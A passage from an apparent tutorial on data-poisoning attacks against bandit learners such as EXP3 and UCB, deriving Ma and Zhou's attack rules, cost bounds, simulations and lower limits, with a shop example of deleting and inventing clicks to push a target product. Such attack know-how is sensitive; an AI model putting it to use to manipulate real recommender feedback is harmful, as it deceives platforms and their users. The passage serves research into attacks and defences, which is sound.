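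True regret is much more informative when the best arm beats every other arm by a gap of at least Δ in each round, because each choice of a worse arm then adds at least Δ to the regret. A learner with true regret R can therefore make at most R/Δ such choices. If R = 1,665 over a million rounds, a gap of 0.1 allows at most 16,650 such choices, or 1.7% of rounds, and a gap of 0.01 allows 17%. Once the gap falls below about 0.0017, the regret bound allows the learner to choose a worse arm in every round.

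In a stochastic bandit, the gap between two arms' average rewards is fixed, so forcing the learner onto a worse arm in nearly every round makes its true regret grow in proportion to the horizon T. Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, presented an attack that does this to any stochastic bandit algorithm without knowing which one it is, while the total change it makes to the rewards grows only logarithmically with T. The fixed gap is also why Wang and colleagues can treat keeping true regret sublinear as the aim of a defence. Ma and Zhou argue that this aim is sufficient for a suboptimal target in the stochastic problem but not in the adversarial one. Even a stochastic learner can be steered while its true regret stays low if the target arm's average equals the best arm's, or if the gap is very small and the horizon is short.

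Zimmert and Seldin introduced a condition, also used by Ito, that covers environments between these extremes. It requires the regret R to be at least the gap Δ times the expected number of choices of worse arms, minus a fixed allowance C. The learner's expected number of such choices is therefore at most (R + C)/Δ. With a regret of 1,665, a gap of 0.1 and an allowance of 5,000, the limit is 66,650 choices, or 6.7% of a million rounds. Every adversarial environment over T rounds meets the condition if the allowance is 2T, but the limit then exceeds the number of rounds and doesn't restrict the learner's choices.

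### What the argument requires

The altered losses must stay in the range that the regret bound covers, which for EXP3 is 0 to 1. Ma and Zhou's attacker reports only losses in this range. If the learner accepted a reported loss of 50, the attacker would have more power but could no longer use the bound to predict the learner's choices.

Ma and Zhou's results also concern averages over the learner's random draws. For single runs, Yang and colleagues use Markov's inequality, by which a quantity that can't be negative has at most a 10% chance of exceeding ten times its average. If the learner chooses non-target arms 3,330 times on average over a million rounds, then in at least 90% of runs it chooses them at most 33,300 times, and the target gets more than 96% of the rounds. Algorithms with high-probability bounds, such as EXP3.P, allow sharper guarantees for single runs.

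Ma and Zhou assume an oblivious environment, whose losses don't depend on the learner's earlier choices. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives everyday examples where they do. Visitors may get used to a new page layout and come to dislike the old one, and a discount may persuade people to try a product they later buy at full price. The toaster's losses, which the attacker passes on, would then depend on how often the shop had shown it. The template would no longer be a fixed table, and the argument would need a regret bound that holds against adaptive adversaries.

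A bound on pseudo-regret is enough for the attack to move the learner to the target. The target is the best arm in every run, so pseudo-regret and expected regret are equal. *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits* (2016) notes that EXP3.P's high-probability bound also holds against adaptive adversaries, and the learner still moves to the target under that bound.

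## The attack when the target arm's loss stays below the maximum

The simpler of Ma and Zhou's two attacks works when the target arm's loss is always at least a fixed amount ρ below 1, the maximum loss. The attacker can then make every other arm look worse than the target without changing the target's losses.

### The rule

When the learner draws the target arm, written a†, the attacker passes on the true loss. When the learner draws any other arm, the attacker reports a loss of 1:

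ℓ̃ₜ = ℓₜ(aₜ) if aₜ = a†, and ℓ̃ₜ = 1 otherwise.

To follow this rule, the attacker only needs to know whether the drawn arm is the target. It doesn't need to forecast the target's loss, because the loss of 1 it reports for any other arm is higher than any loss the target can have. It doesn't need to know the other arm's true loss either, since it overwrites it. The distance ρ and the learner's regret rate affect how well the attack works, but not what the attacker does.

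The attacker doesn't change the loss in rounds where the learner chooses the target arm, so the total change to the losses depends on how often the learner chooses another arm.

The attacker still has to continue the attack until the last round, because EXP3 never reduces an arm's selection probability to zero. Suppose there are two arms, the target's loss is 0.5, the learning rate is 0.00083, and the other arm's selection probability has fallen to 0.001. Each time EXP3 draws the target, the target's weight falls by about 0.04%, so the other arm's probability slowly rises. When EXP3 eventually draws the other arm, the attacker reports a loss of 1. EXP3 divides this by 0.001 to get an estimated loss of 1,000, and the other arm's weight falls by about 57%. Without the attacker, a true loss of 0 would leave that weight unchanged, and the other arm's probability would keep rising.

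### Proof that the attack works

Suppose the learner's regret is at most MT^α for every table of losses between 0 and 1, where M does not depend on T and α is less than 1. Suppose also that the target's loss is at most 1 − ρ in every round, for some ρ greater than 0. Ma and Zhou proved that the learner then chooses arms other than the target at most MT^α/ρ times on average, and that the expected attack cost is also at most MT^α/ρ.

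The proof applies the learner's guarantee to the template from the previous section, the fixed table of losses that the attacker would report for each arm. In the row for round t, the target's entry is ℓₜ(a†) and every other entry is 1. The guarantee gives

E[ Σₜ ℓ̃ₜ(aₜ) ] − minₐ Σₜ ℓ̃ₜ(a) ≤ MT^α.

The target has the lowest loss in every row, so it is the best single arm, and the second term equals Σₜ ℓₜ(a†). The left-hand side is then a sum of differences, one for each round. If the learner draws the target, the difference is zero. If it draws another arm, the difference is 1 − ℓₜ(a†), which is at least ρ. Let N be the number of rounds in which the learner draws another arm. The observed regret is then at least ρ times the average of N, so

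ρ E[N] ≤ MT^α, and therefore E[N] ≤ MT^α/ρ.

The attack cost is zero whenever the learner draws the target. In every other round, the attacker raises the loss from ℓₜ(aₜ) to 1, a change of at most 1. The total cost C therefore cannot exceed N, which gives

E[C] ≤ E[N] ≤ MT^α/ρ.

Since α is less than 1, this limit grows more slowly than T. The learner chooses the target arm in all but o(T) rounds and the attack cost is o(T), so the attacker has hijacked the learner.

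For EXP3 with the best learning rate, α is 1/2 and M is √(2K log K), which is about 1.67 for two arms and 6.8 for ten. If ρ is 0.5 and there are a million rounds, the limit on choices of other arms is about 13,600 with ten arms, compared with the 3,330 already calculated for two.

### What makes a learner cheap to hijack

A better regret bound makes a learner easier to steer and also reduces the upper limit on the attack cost, because the limit MT^α/ρ applies to that cost too. If M is 1 and ρ is 0.5, a regret rate of 2/3, as in the first bound for EXP3, limits the attack cost over a million rounds to 20,000, and a rate of 1/2 limits it to 2,000. Over 100 million rounds, the limits are about 431,000 and 20,000. Because these are upper limits, a learner with a weak guarantee may still have a low attack cost. Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*,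 had already noted that a no-regret learner's efficiency would "backfire" under attack. They studied reinforcement learning, in which the learner's actions also affect the situations it faces later.

The limit does not depend on how much worse the target is than the other arms. Whether another arm's true loss is 0 or 0.9, the learner receives a loss of 1, so it makes the same choices. The true loss affects only the size of each change, which is 1 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. Promoting a target that is far worse than the other arms therefore requires larger changes, but the learner moves to it just as quickly.

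The distance ρ matters much more, because halving it doubles the limit. The attack still works if ρ shrinks as the horizon T grows, as long as it shrinks more slowly than T^(α−1), which is 1/√T for EXP3.

Attacks on UCB have a similar limit. Zeng and colleagues studied attacks that add fake records before a platform starts operating. If the target's average loss is a fixed distance below 1, the attacker only needs to make the other arms look worse, which takes on the order of K log T fake records. If that distance is much smaller than (K log T/T)^(1/3), which is about 0.03 for two arms and a million rounds, the attacks that use the fewest fake records must also make the target look better.

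Click data do not strictly meet Ma and Zhou's condition, because every visitor who doesn't click produces a loss of 1. The proof still works if each product has a fixed click rate and visitors decide independently, because the average gap between the target's loss and 1 can then replace ρ. Suppose 6% of visitors would click on the kettle and 4% on the toaster, and the attacker deletes every click on the kettle. Each time EXP3 shows the kettle, its observed regret grows by 0.04 on average. Over a million visits, EXP3 therefore shows the kettle at most about 41,600 times.

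Only 6% of those visits produce a click, so the attacker deletes at most about 2,500 clicks on average. The shop shows the toaster to at least 958,400 visitors and gets at least 19,000 fewer genuine clicks than if it had always shown the kettle. This calculation would fail if the toaster's click rate could drop to zero for long periods, because showing the kettle would then add nothing to the observed regret.

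### The attack on EXP3 in simulation

Ma and Zhou tested the rule in the two-armed simulation from the earlier sections, where the target's loss is always 0.5 and the other arm's is always 0. Over a million rounds, the attack raised the target's share of EXP3's choices from 1.5% to 98.5%.

Without the attack, the true regret would have been about 7,500 instead of 492,750. The attack therefore added about 485,000 to the learner's losses, roughly 33 for each unit by which the attacker changed the observed losses.

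Ma and Zhou also ran the attack over three shorter horizons. In the table below, the second column gives the theorem's limit on how many times EXP3 chooses the other arm if it uses the best learning rate for that horizon. The third column gives how many times EXP3 chose that arm in the simulation, which is also the attack cost because each of these choices requires a change of exactly 1.

| Rounds | Limit at the best learning rate | Choices of the other arm | Share of rounds on the target |
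|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 105 | 185 | 81.5% |
| 10,000 | 333 | 872 | 91.3% |
| 100,000 | 1,053 | 3,670 | 96.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 3,330 | 14,500 | 98.5% |

As the theorem predicts, the cost per round falls as the horizon grows, from 0.185 to 0.0145. But the total cost grows somewhat faster than √T. Each tenfold increase in the horizon multiplies it by 4.0 to 4.7, compared with 3.2 for √T, although the factor gets smaller each time.

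The simulated costs exceed the limits in the second column because EXP3 evidently wasn't using the best learning rate. Ma and Zhou do not state which rate they used. The decreasing learning rate that Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi analysed for an unknown horizon would not explain the difference, because its regret bound of about 2,355 for a million rounds allows at most 4,710 choices of the other arm.

If the simulation used a constant learning rate η, the general regret bound (log K)/η + ηTK/2 limits its possible values. The observed regret at a million rounds was 7,250, which is within the bound only if η is below about 0.000097 or above about 0.0072. The rate must therefore have been at least 8.6 times smaller or larger than the rate that minimizes the bound.

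A learning rate that was too small would fit the results well. The altered losses differ by 0.5, so the log ratio of the two weights shifts in the target's favour by 0.5η per round on average. The resulting selection probabilities add up to roughly (2 log 2)/η choices of the other arm, which is about 1,700 at the best learning rate and about 14,400 at a rate of 0.000096. Without an attack, the true losses also differ by 0.5, so an equally slow learner would choose the target about 14,400 times before settling on the other arm, which is close to the 1.5% in the simulation. If this is the explanation, hijacking a well-tuned EXP3 would require much less total change to the losses than the simulation suggests.

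### Earlier attacks on stochastic bandits

The idea of leaving the target arm's losses unchanged and raising those of the other arms goes back to the "oracle attack" of Jun and colleagues. Their attacker knows every arm's average loss. When the learner draws an arm other than the target, the attacker adds just enough loss to make that arm worse than the target by a small margin on average. An arm that is already worse by this margin needs no change. If the learner's regret grows logarithmically with T, so does the attack cost.

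A real attacker would rarely know these averages. Jun and colleagues considered adding a fixed amount to the loss of every other arm, but this works only if the amount exceeds the largest gap between the target and a better arm. An attacker who doesn't know the gap could choose too small an amount and fail, or too large an amount and waste money. Their attacks on UCB and ε-greedy instead calculate each change from the losses so far.

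Liu and Shroff found a way to steer a learner to the target arm without knowing which algorithm it uses. The attacker sees each true loss before altering it, so it can keep accurate averages even though the learner sees altered losses. When the learner draws another arm, the attacker estimates how much better that arm is than the target, adds a margin for uncertainty, and raises the loss by the total. The margin shrinks as the attacker collects data. In simulations with two arms and 100,000 rounds, this attack altered the losses by much more in total against UCB than the attack Jun and colleagues had designed for that algorithm, but only slightly more against ε-greedy.

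Both papers allow payoffs of any size, so the attacker has no worst value to report. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, studied stochastic bandits with rewards between 0 and 1. Like Ma and Zhou's attacker, theirs reports a reward of 0, equivalent to a loss of 1, whenever the learner chooses an arm other than the target.

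Against UCB, the expected cost of this attack is at most of order (K − 1) log T/μ², where μ is the target's average reward, or the average distance of its loss from 1. Halving μ quadruples this bound but only doubles the one for EXP3. This is because the proof divides each algorithm's regret bound by the gap between arms, and the UCB regret bound that Rangi and colleagues use already grows as the gap shrinks, while EXP3's does not depend on the gap.

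Rangi and colleagues acknowledge that reporting a reward of 0 may lower the reward more than necessary, and they also analyse an attack that lowers it by twice the estimated gap between the arm and the target. This second attack works in a stochastic bandit because past averages help predict future rewards. In an adversarial environment, an arm that has done badly for 10,000 rounds may do well in the next one, and a reduction based on its average could be too small. Reporting a reward of 0 is cruder but needs no averages, and Ma and Zhou's result shows that it works for any sequence of losses, provided that the target's loss stays below 1 − ρ.

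The attacker's task is harder in reinforcement learning because an action with a low immediate reward may lead to higher rewards later. Rakhsha and colleagues also leave the rewards for target actions unchanged, but their attacker has to work out how much to lower the other rewards. It faces a series of learners and gives the first ones rewards of 0 or 1 decided by a coin toss, which makes them explore the whole environment. The attacker uses what it observes to plan its attack on later learners.

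All these attacks rely on making one arm look worse without affecting how the others look, and a learner that assumes a linear relationship between arms can prevent this. *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (Wang, Xu and Wang, 2021) gives an example with three arms, in which the average rewards of the two non-target arms always add up to four times the target's. If the target's average reward is 0.1, at least one of the other arms must have an average reward of 0.2 or more. If an attacker got the learner to choose the target in nearly every round, the learner would also receive accurate data about the target's reward. LinUCB, a version of UCB that uses the linear relationship, could then infer that one of the other arms is better.

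*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) extends this result to reinforcement learning problems with a linear structure. It gives an exact test for whether an attacker can impose a chosen pattern of behaviour on every no-regret learner at an attack cost of o(T). When the attacker cannot, a standard algorithm that uses the linear structure resists such attacks without any special defence. EXP3 lacks this protection in a linear bandit problem because it keeps a separate weight for each arm and does not use any relationship between them.

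## The attack when the target arm can have the maximum loss

Reporting a loss of 1 for every other arm works only if the target's own loss is usually lower. Suppose no visitor ever clicks on the toaster, the target, so its loss is 1 in every round. If the attacker deletes every click on the kettle, EXP3 receives a loss of 1 whichever product it shows, so on average it shows each to half the visitors. The attacker can't make the kettle look worse, because 1 is the maximum loss.

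The failed attack also requires changing many losses. If every visitor would have clicked on the kettle, the attacker changes the loss from 0 to 1 in about 500,000 of a million rounds, and the algorithm still shows the toaster only half the time.

The attacker therefore also has to make the target look better, which means lowering its loss in nearly every round. Ma and Zhou's second attack keeps the total change to the losses at o(T) by lowering the target's loss by a smaller amount each round.

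### Why the gap has to shrink

We first consider an attacker who always reports a loss of 1 − g for the toaster, with a fixed gap g, and a loss of 1 for the kettle. With the best learning rate, EXP3's regret over a million rounds is at most about 1,665, so it shows the kettle at most about 1,665/g times. The attacker changes the loss by up to 1 in each of those rounds and by g in each round when EXP3 shows the toaster.

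A gap of 0.5 limits the kettle to 3,330 rounds, but the attack cost on the toaster is then nearly 500,000. A gap of 0.002 limits the toaster's attack cost to 2,000, but EXP3 could then show the kettle in more than 830,000 rounds without exceeding its regret bound. For a gap of g, the limits are 1,665/g for the kettle and 1,000,000g for the toaster. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at a gap of about 0.041, where the total attack cost is at most about 81,600.

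That gap is right only for a million rounds. With any fixed gap, the average change the attacker makes to the losses per round never goes to zero. If the attacker kept using this gap for 100 million rounds, the changes to the toaster's loss alone would total about 4 million, which is still about 0.04 per round.

Ma and Zhou's rule uses a gap that depends on the round number t:

ℓ̃ₜ = min{ℓₜ(aₜ), 1 − t^(α+ε−1)} if aₜ = a†, and ℓ̃ₜ = 1 otherwise.

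The attacker chooses ε, a number between 0 and 1 − α. When the learner draws the target in round t, the attacker caps the reported loss at 1 − t^(α+ε−1) and leaves any true loss below the cap unchanged. For EXP3, α is 1/2, so with ε = 1/4 the cap is t^(−1/4) below the maximum loss of 1. That gap is 1 in the first round, 0.5 in round 16, 0.1 in round 10,000 and about 0.03 in round 1,000,000.

Two requirements limit ε. The gap must go to zero so that the average cost does too, which requires α + ε < 1. The gaps must also add up to more than the learner's regret bound, because their sum is the minimum observed regret if the learner never chooses the target. This sum is about T^(α+ε)/(α+ε). With ε = 0, it would be about 2,000 for EXP3 over a million rounds, hardly more than the bound of 1,665, so EXP3 could choose other arms in most rounds. With ε = 1/4, it is about 42,200, or 25 times the bound.

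Unlike the simpler rule, this one depends on the regret rate α, so the attacker must know α or an upper bound on it. If the attacker overestimates α, the attack still succeeds but changes the losses more than necessary. It can also succeed after a modest underestimate. The gap t^(−1/4) still works against any learner with a regret rate below 3/4, although a learner with a rate of 2/3 may choose other arms in up to order T^(11/12) rounds. The attacker doesn't need to know the horizon.

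### Proof that the attack works

As before, we assume the learner's regret is at most MT^α for every table of losses between 0 and 1. We write gₜ for the gap t^(α+ε−1) and N for the number of rounds in which the learner draws an arm other than the target.

1. The rule defines a template. In round t, the target's entry is min{ℓₜ(a†), 1 − gₜ} and every other entry is 1. All entries lie between 0 and 1, and none depends on which arm the learner draws in that round, so the learner's guarantee applies.
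2. The target has the lowest entry in every row and is therefore the best single arm. Each time the learner draws another arm, it adds at least gₜ to its observed regret.
3. The gap never increases, so in all T rounds it is at least as large as in the last one, T^(α+ε−1). The observed regret is therefore at least T^(α+ε−1) E[N]. Since it is also at most MT^α,

   E[N] ≤ MT^α / T^(α+ε−1) = MT^(1−ε).

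4. Every round on another arm costs the attacker at most 1, so these rounds cost at most MT^(1−ε) on average.
5. Every round on the target costs at most gₜ, because the attacker never lowers the loss by more than the gap. Even if the learner drew the target in all T rounds, this would cost at most Σₜ gₜ ≤ T^(α+ε)/(α+ε).

Adding the last two limits gives

E[C] ≤ MT^(1−ε) + T^(α+ε)/(α+ε).

Both exponents are below 1 when 0 < ε < 1 − α. The learner then chooses the target in all but o(T) rounds and the attack cost is o(T), so the attack hijacks the learner even if the target has the maximum loss in every round.

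### Choosing ε

A larger ε makes the gap shrink more slowly. The target then stands out more clearly and the learner makes fewer other choices, but each round on the target costs more. As T grows, the term with the larger exponent dominates the cost. The exponent 1 − ε falls as ε rises and the exponent α + ε grows, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

1 − ε = α + ε, which gives ε = (1 − α)/2.

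Both exponents are then (1 + α)/2. For EXP3, ε is 1/4 and the attack cost is of order T^(3/4), compared with √T when the target's loss stays a fixed distance below 1. For a learner with a regret rate of 2/3, ε would be 1/6 and the attack cost would be of order T^(5/6). A better regret bound therefore lowers the attack cost here too. Ma and Zhou leave open whether another attack could achieve a lower rate.

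The table gives the limits from the proof for EXP3 with two arms, a million rounds and the best learning rate.

| ε | Gap in the last round | Limit on other choices | Limit on cost of target rounds | Limit on total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.004 | 418,000 | 6,600 | 425,000 |
| 0.25 | 0.032 | 52,700 | 42,200 | 94,800 |
| 0.40 | 0.251 | 6,600 | 279,000 | 286,000 |

An attacker might not want the ε that gives the lowest limit on the cost. Raising ε from 0.25 to 0.40 triples that limit, but cuts the limit on how often the algorithm chooses other arms from 5.3% of rounds to 0.7%. A seller who earns money on every sale might find that tradeoff worthwhile.

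The exponents also describe only long horizons, and over shorter ones a different ε may require less total change to the losses. In *Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing*, Ma, Wu and Zhu (2021) used the same shrinking gap to steer several learners in a repeated game. The ε that required the least change in their simulations was between 0.3 and 0.4, although the theory gives 0.25, and this best value moved towards 0.25 as they lengthened the horizon.

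Even with the best ε, the average cost falls slowly. At ε = 1/4, the upper bound on the total cost is about 3T^(3/4), which averages 0.3 per round over 10,000 rounds, 0.095 over a million and 0.03 over 100 million. Halving the average takes 16 times as many rounds, compared with four times as many when the total cost is of order √T.

Click records can't represent a loss of 0.9. The attacker can instead invent a click on the toaster with probability gₜ each time EXP3 shows it, which lowers the loss by gₜ on average. Ma and colleagues tested this kind of randomisation in their games, and it worked almost as well as reporting the intermediate values.

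In the shop, an attacker using t^(−1/4) would invent at most about 42,200 toaster clicks over a million visitors. EXP3 would show the kettle at most 52,700 times, so if 6% of visitors would click on it, the attacker would delete at most about 3,200 kettle clicks. Nearly all of the attacker's changes would then be invented toaster clicks.

### When the target rarely has a high loss

An attacker may not know in advance whether the target's loss will reach the maximum. Using the capped rule as a precaution requires fairly little extra change to the losses if the maximum is rarely approached. Ma and Zhou prove that the total change returns to the lower rate, order T^α, when the target's loss is rarely near 1.

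To see why, suppose that the target's loss exceeds 1 − ρ in only B of the T rounds. In the other rounds, the target's loss in the template is at least ρ lower than that of any other arm, as it is under the simpler rule. The learner's regret bound therefore means that it can choose other arms at most MT^α/ρ times in those rounds. It might choose another arm in every one of the remaining B rounds, so it chooses other arms at most MT^α/ρ + B times in total.

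Changing the target arm's losses also adds little to the attack cost. Once the gap has shrunk below ρ, the cap is higher than the target's usual loss, and the attacker lowers the target's loss only in the bad rounds. The attack cost before that point is bounded by a constant that doesn't depend on T. If B is at most of order T^α, so is the total attack cost.

For example, suppose the toaster's loss is 1 in 1,000 of a million rounds and 0.5 in the rest. EXP3 with the best learning rate shows the kettle at most 3,330 + 1,000 = 4,330 times on average. With ε = 1/4, the attacker changes the toaster's losses by at most about 240 in total, even if the 1,000 bad rounds come at the start, when the gap is widest. The changes to all losses add up to at most about 4,600, compared with the general limit of 94,800.

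If the toaster's loss never went above 0.5, the cap would affect only the first 15 rounds and add about 2 to the attack cost. With a constant loss of 0.9, it would affect nearly 10,000 rounds and add about 330. The cap adds more when the target's usual loss is close to the maximum, because the cap takes longer to reach that loss.

### The attack on EXP3 in simulation

Ma and Zhou tested the capped rule on EXP3 with two arms whose true losses were as far apart as possible, 1 for the target and 0 for the other. They ran it over four horizons with three values of ε. With a million rounds and ε = 0.25, EXP3 chose the target in 92.4% of rounds, and the attack cost was about 114,000.

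EXP3 chose the other arm in the remaining 76,000 rounds. In each of these, the attacker changed the loss by exactly 1, from 0 to 1. That leaves about 38,000 of the total change, or a third, for the rounds on the target. The formula for the gap gives a similar figure. The gaps add up to 42,200 over all million rounds, and to between 36,000 and 40,000 without the 76,000 rounds on the other arm, depending on when those rounds occurred.

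EXP3's observed regret was the sum of the gaps in those 76,000 rounds, roughly 4,000, or 0.004 per round. Its true regret was 924,000, because each time it chose the target, it incurred a loss of 1 when it could have had 0.

The attacker's changes to the losses totaled about eight times the 14,500 in the earlier simulation, where the target's loss was always 0.5, and EXP3 chose the target in a smaller share of the rounds. Because the target's true loss was always above the cap, the attacker also had to alter the loss in every round, not only when EXP3 drew the other arm, so an intruder with only occasional access to the data could not have carried out this attack.

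EXP3 chose the other arm 76,000 times, and the attack cost was 114,000. Both figures exceed the limits for the best learning rate, which are 52,700 and 94,800, so EXP3 was evidently using a different rate here too.

### Promoting a target to UCB

An attack on UCB faces the same obstacle when the target's average loss is close to 1. In *Beyond Reward Suppression*, Zeng and colleagues showed this with film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, counting four stars or more as a success. Their target, the film *Glitter*, had 11 successes in 669 ratings, an average loss of about 0.98. They first tried reporting the worst possible rating whenever UCB chose one of nine popular rivals. Over a million rounds, UCB still chose the rivals nearly half the time, and adding more rivals increased that share.

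When every arm's average loss is about 1, UCB's choice depends on its uncertainty margins, so it picks the arm with the fewest observations. It therefore keeps returning to each non-target arm, which keeps the number of observations roughly equal across arms.

If an attacker can add fake records only before the platform starts operating, and uses only unfavorable ones, they must give each rival about as many records as the target will eventually have, which is of order T. Adding favorable records for the target reduces that number. If these lower the target's average loss by ρ, each rival needs only enough records to bring its margin below about ρ.

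The attack needs the fewest records in total when it uses twice as many favorable records as unfavorable ones. Genuine ratings dilute the favorable records, so holding the target's average loss down by ρ for T rounds takes about ρT favorable records. UCB's margin shrinks with the square root of the number of records, so the number of unfavorable records needed is proportional to 1/ρ². Raising ρ by 1% therefore increases the first number by 1% and reduces the second by about 2%. These changes cancel when the first number is twice the second.

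For two arms and a million rounds, ρ is about 0.04, and the attack uses roughly 59,000 fake records, about 39,600 favorable ones for the target and 19,800 unfavorable ones for its rival. Zeng and colleagues' attack on Thompson sampling has the same two-to-one split. Their attack on ε-greedy splits the records equally, because the rival's records must outweigh good ratings it may receive when the algorithm picks it at random, and the number needed for this is proportional to 1/ρ.

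Zeng and colleagues also proved that when the target's average loss is close enough to 1, every attack on UCB whose cost is of the optimal order, T^(2/3)(K log T)^(1/3), must devote a share of that cost to promoting the target, and this share does not vanish as T grows. This holds even if the attacker tolerates some choices of other arms, as long as their number is at most of the same order as the cost. In every run of the MovieLens experiment, the attack that combined both kinds of record made UCB choose *Glitter* in every round after the platform started operating.

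The same paper compares its attack with the fixed-schedule attack of Xu and colleagues, which also makes the target look better for a while. The total change that attack makes to the losses grows with the inverse square of the distance between the target's average loss and 1, so it is no longer o(T) when the distance is very small. When the distance is zero, the fixed-schedule attack has no valid schedule, but the newer attack still works.

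The exponents 2/3 and 3/4 do not show that UCB is easier to hijack than EXP3, because the settings differ in almost every respect. Zeng and colleagues assume that each arm's genuine ratings come from a fixed distribution, while Ma and Zhou allow any sequence of losses. Zeng and colleagues' attacker adds fake records in advance and can't react to the learner's choices, while Ma and Zhou's attacker can alter the loss in every round. The first attack is measured by the number of fake records and the second by the total size of the changes. The theorem for UCB also assumes that the platform starts with only a few genuine ratings of each product and treats every record as genuine.

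## How much an attack must cost

The proofs for both attacks give only upper limits on the cost, so a better attack might cost far less. Ma and Zhou partly settled this by proving a lower limit for attacks on EXP3. EXP3 stops choosing an arm only after receiving enough loss from it, and if the arm is a good one, the attacker has to supply that loss.

### How quickly EXP3 can drop an arm

Suppose arm a has selection probability πₜ(a) in round t. If EXP3 draws another arm, the weight of a stays the same and no other weight rises, so the probability of a cannot fall. If EXP3 draws a and receives the loss ℓ̃ₜ, it multiplies the weight of a by exp(−ηℓ̃ₜ/πₜ(a)). The sum of all weights does not rise, so

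πₜ₊₁(a) ≥ πₜ(a) exp(−ηℓ̃ₜ/πₜ(a)) ≥ πₜ(a) − ηℓ̃ₜ.

The second step uses the inequality e^(−x) ≥ 1 − x.

A reported loss of 1 therefore lowers an arm's selection probability by at most the learning rate η, however rarely EXP3 draws the arm. In the example from the first section, one missed click cut the toaster's probability from 1% to about 0.92%. This drop of about 0.0008 is large relative to 1%, but still slightly smaller than the learning rate of 0.00083.

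Let L(a) be the total loss that EXP3 receives from arm a over all the rounds in which it draws that arm. Adding up the drops shows that the arm's probability never falls below π₁(a) − ηL(a). The expected number of times EXP3 draws the arm, E[N(a)], is the sum of its expected selection probabilities, so

E[N(a)] ≥ Tπ₁(a) − ηT E[L(a)].

Ma and Zhou base their lower bound on this lemma. For example, if an arm's reported loss is always 0, EXP3 draws it at least T/K times on average, because the probability of drawing it never drops below the initial 1/K.

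### The minimum cost against EXP3

The proof uses the same two arms as the first simulation: the target's loss is always 0.5 and the other arm's is always 0. Suppose an attack succeeds, so that EXP3 draws the other arm in only a small share s of the rounds on average. Its initial probability is 1/2. The lemma then gives s ≥ 1/2 − ηE[L], where L is the total loss EXP3 receives from the other arm, and therefore

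E[L] ≥ (1/2 − s)/η.

The other arm's true loss is 0, so the attacker has added all of L. The attack cost is at least as large:

E[C] ≥ (1/2 − s)/η.

As the horizon T grows, s goes to zero for a successful attack and the minimum cost approaches 1/(2η). If the learning rate is η = βT^(−α), with β constant and α between 1/2 and 1, this equals T^α/(2β). EXP3's regret bound at this learning rate is also of order T^α. EXP3 is therefore a learner with regret rate α that no attack can hijack on these losses at a cost below order T^α.

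For two arms and a million rounds, the best learning rate is about 0.00083, and the minimum cost of an attack at that rate is about 600. The minimum is still about 480 if the attacker needs only 90% of the rounds. The simple attack reports a loss of 1 for every arm except the target. Its proof gives an upper limit of 3,330 on the cost, and adding up the selection probabilities gave an estimate of about 1,700. A better attack could therefore reduce this estimated cost by at most about two thirds.

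At a learning rate of about 0.000096, which would explain the simulated cost of 14,500, the minimum is about 5,100.

### Whether knowing the algorithm helps

Ma and Zhou state their theorem for victim-agnostic attacks, but their proof requires only that the attack succeed against this version of EXP3, however the attacker decides what to report. The minimum therefore also applies to an attacker who knows that the learner runs EXP3, can compute its selection probabilities in every round and knows all future true losses. The proof does not cover an attacker who knows the learner's future random draws, because the lemma assumes that EXP3 draws each arm as often as its selection probabilities imply.

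Larger changes don't help either, because the lemma holds for any nonnegative reported loss, even one far above 1. To push the other arm's probability from 1/2 down to 0.1% with a single report, an attacker would have to report a loss of about 4,150, much more than the minimum of 600.

An attacker who knows only the regret rate α can't rule out that the learner is a slow version of EXP3, so the attacker must be prepared for a cost of order T^α. Against other learners with the same guarantee, the cost may be much lower. The table shows this for EXP3 with two arms, a million rounds and different learning rates.

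| Learning rate | Regret bound | Minimum attack cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0083 | 8,400 | 60 |
| 0.00083 | 1,665 | 600 |
| 0.000083 | 8,400 | 6,000 |
| 0.0000083 | 83,300 | 60,000 |

A learning rate ten times too high and one ten times too low have the same regret bound, but the minimum attack cost is 100 times higher at the low rate. Slow learning therefore protects EXP3, but a weak guarantee alone does not. In the two rows with slow learning, the minimum attack cost is about 70% of the regret bound, so each unit of added attack cost raises the learner's regret bound by about 1.4 units.

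The figure of 600 also depends on the other arm's true loss being 0. In the shop, 94% of visitors don't click on the kettle, and each of them produces a genuine loss of 1. EXP3 must still receive a total loss of about 600 from the kettle before the probability of showing the kettle can approach zero, but genuine visitors supply most of that loss. If an attacker deletes every click on the kettle, the lemma guarantees only about 600 displays of the kettle, which would contain about 36 clicks to delete.

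### The gap that remains

The abstract of Ma and Zhou's paper says that the lower limit matches the cost of their attack. The body of the paper restricts this to the easier case, in which the target's loss stays a fixed distance below 1 or comes closer to 1 in at most order T^α rounds. In that case, the attack's cost and the lower limit are both of order T^α. If the target can have the maximum loss in every round, the attack costs up to order T^((1+α)/2), while the lower limit is still of order T^α. Ma and Zhou leave this gap as an open problem.

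For EXP3, the exponent of T is 3/4 for the attack with the shrinking gap and 1/2 for the minimum. With the best learning rate and a million rounds, the proven limits are 94,800 and 600, respectively. Their ratio grows in proportion to T^(1/4), so multiplying the horizon by 10,000 multiplies the ratio by ten. The exponents are closer together for learners with worse regret rates. If α is 0.9, for example, they are 0.95 and 0.9.

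The lemma cannot close this gap because it covers only the loss added to the other arm. In the harder case, the attacker also lowers the target's loss in almost every round, and these reductions account for up to 42,200 of the 94,800. Raising the lower limit would require a proof that any successful attacker must make changes like these. Finding an attack that succeeds without them would also close the gap.

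For UCB, Zeng and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of fake records an attacker must add before the platform starts operating. Such a proof is missing for EXP3. They consider the last round in which UCB picks the target. If the attack has succeeded, UCB has by then collected at least T/3 genuine observations of the target, and their average is close to the target's true mean reward. To keep the target's average reward higher by ρ despite these observations, the attacker needs on the order of ρT favorable records.

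This requirement and a similar one for unfavorable records together imply a minimum cost of the same order as the cost of the attack. The argument depends on the averages that UCB keeps, so it does not apply to EXP3, which does not keep averages.

### How much regret a small budget can cause

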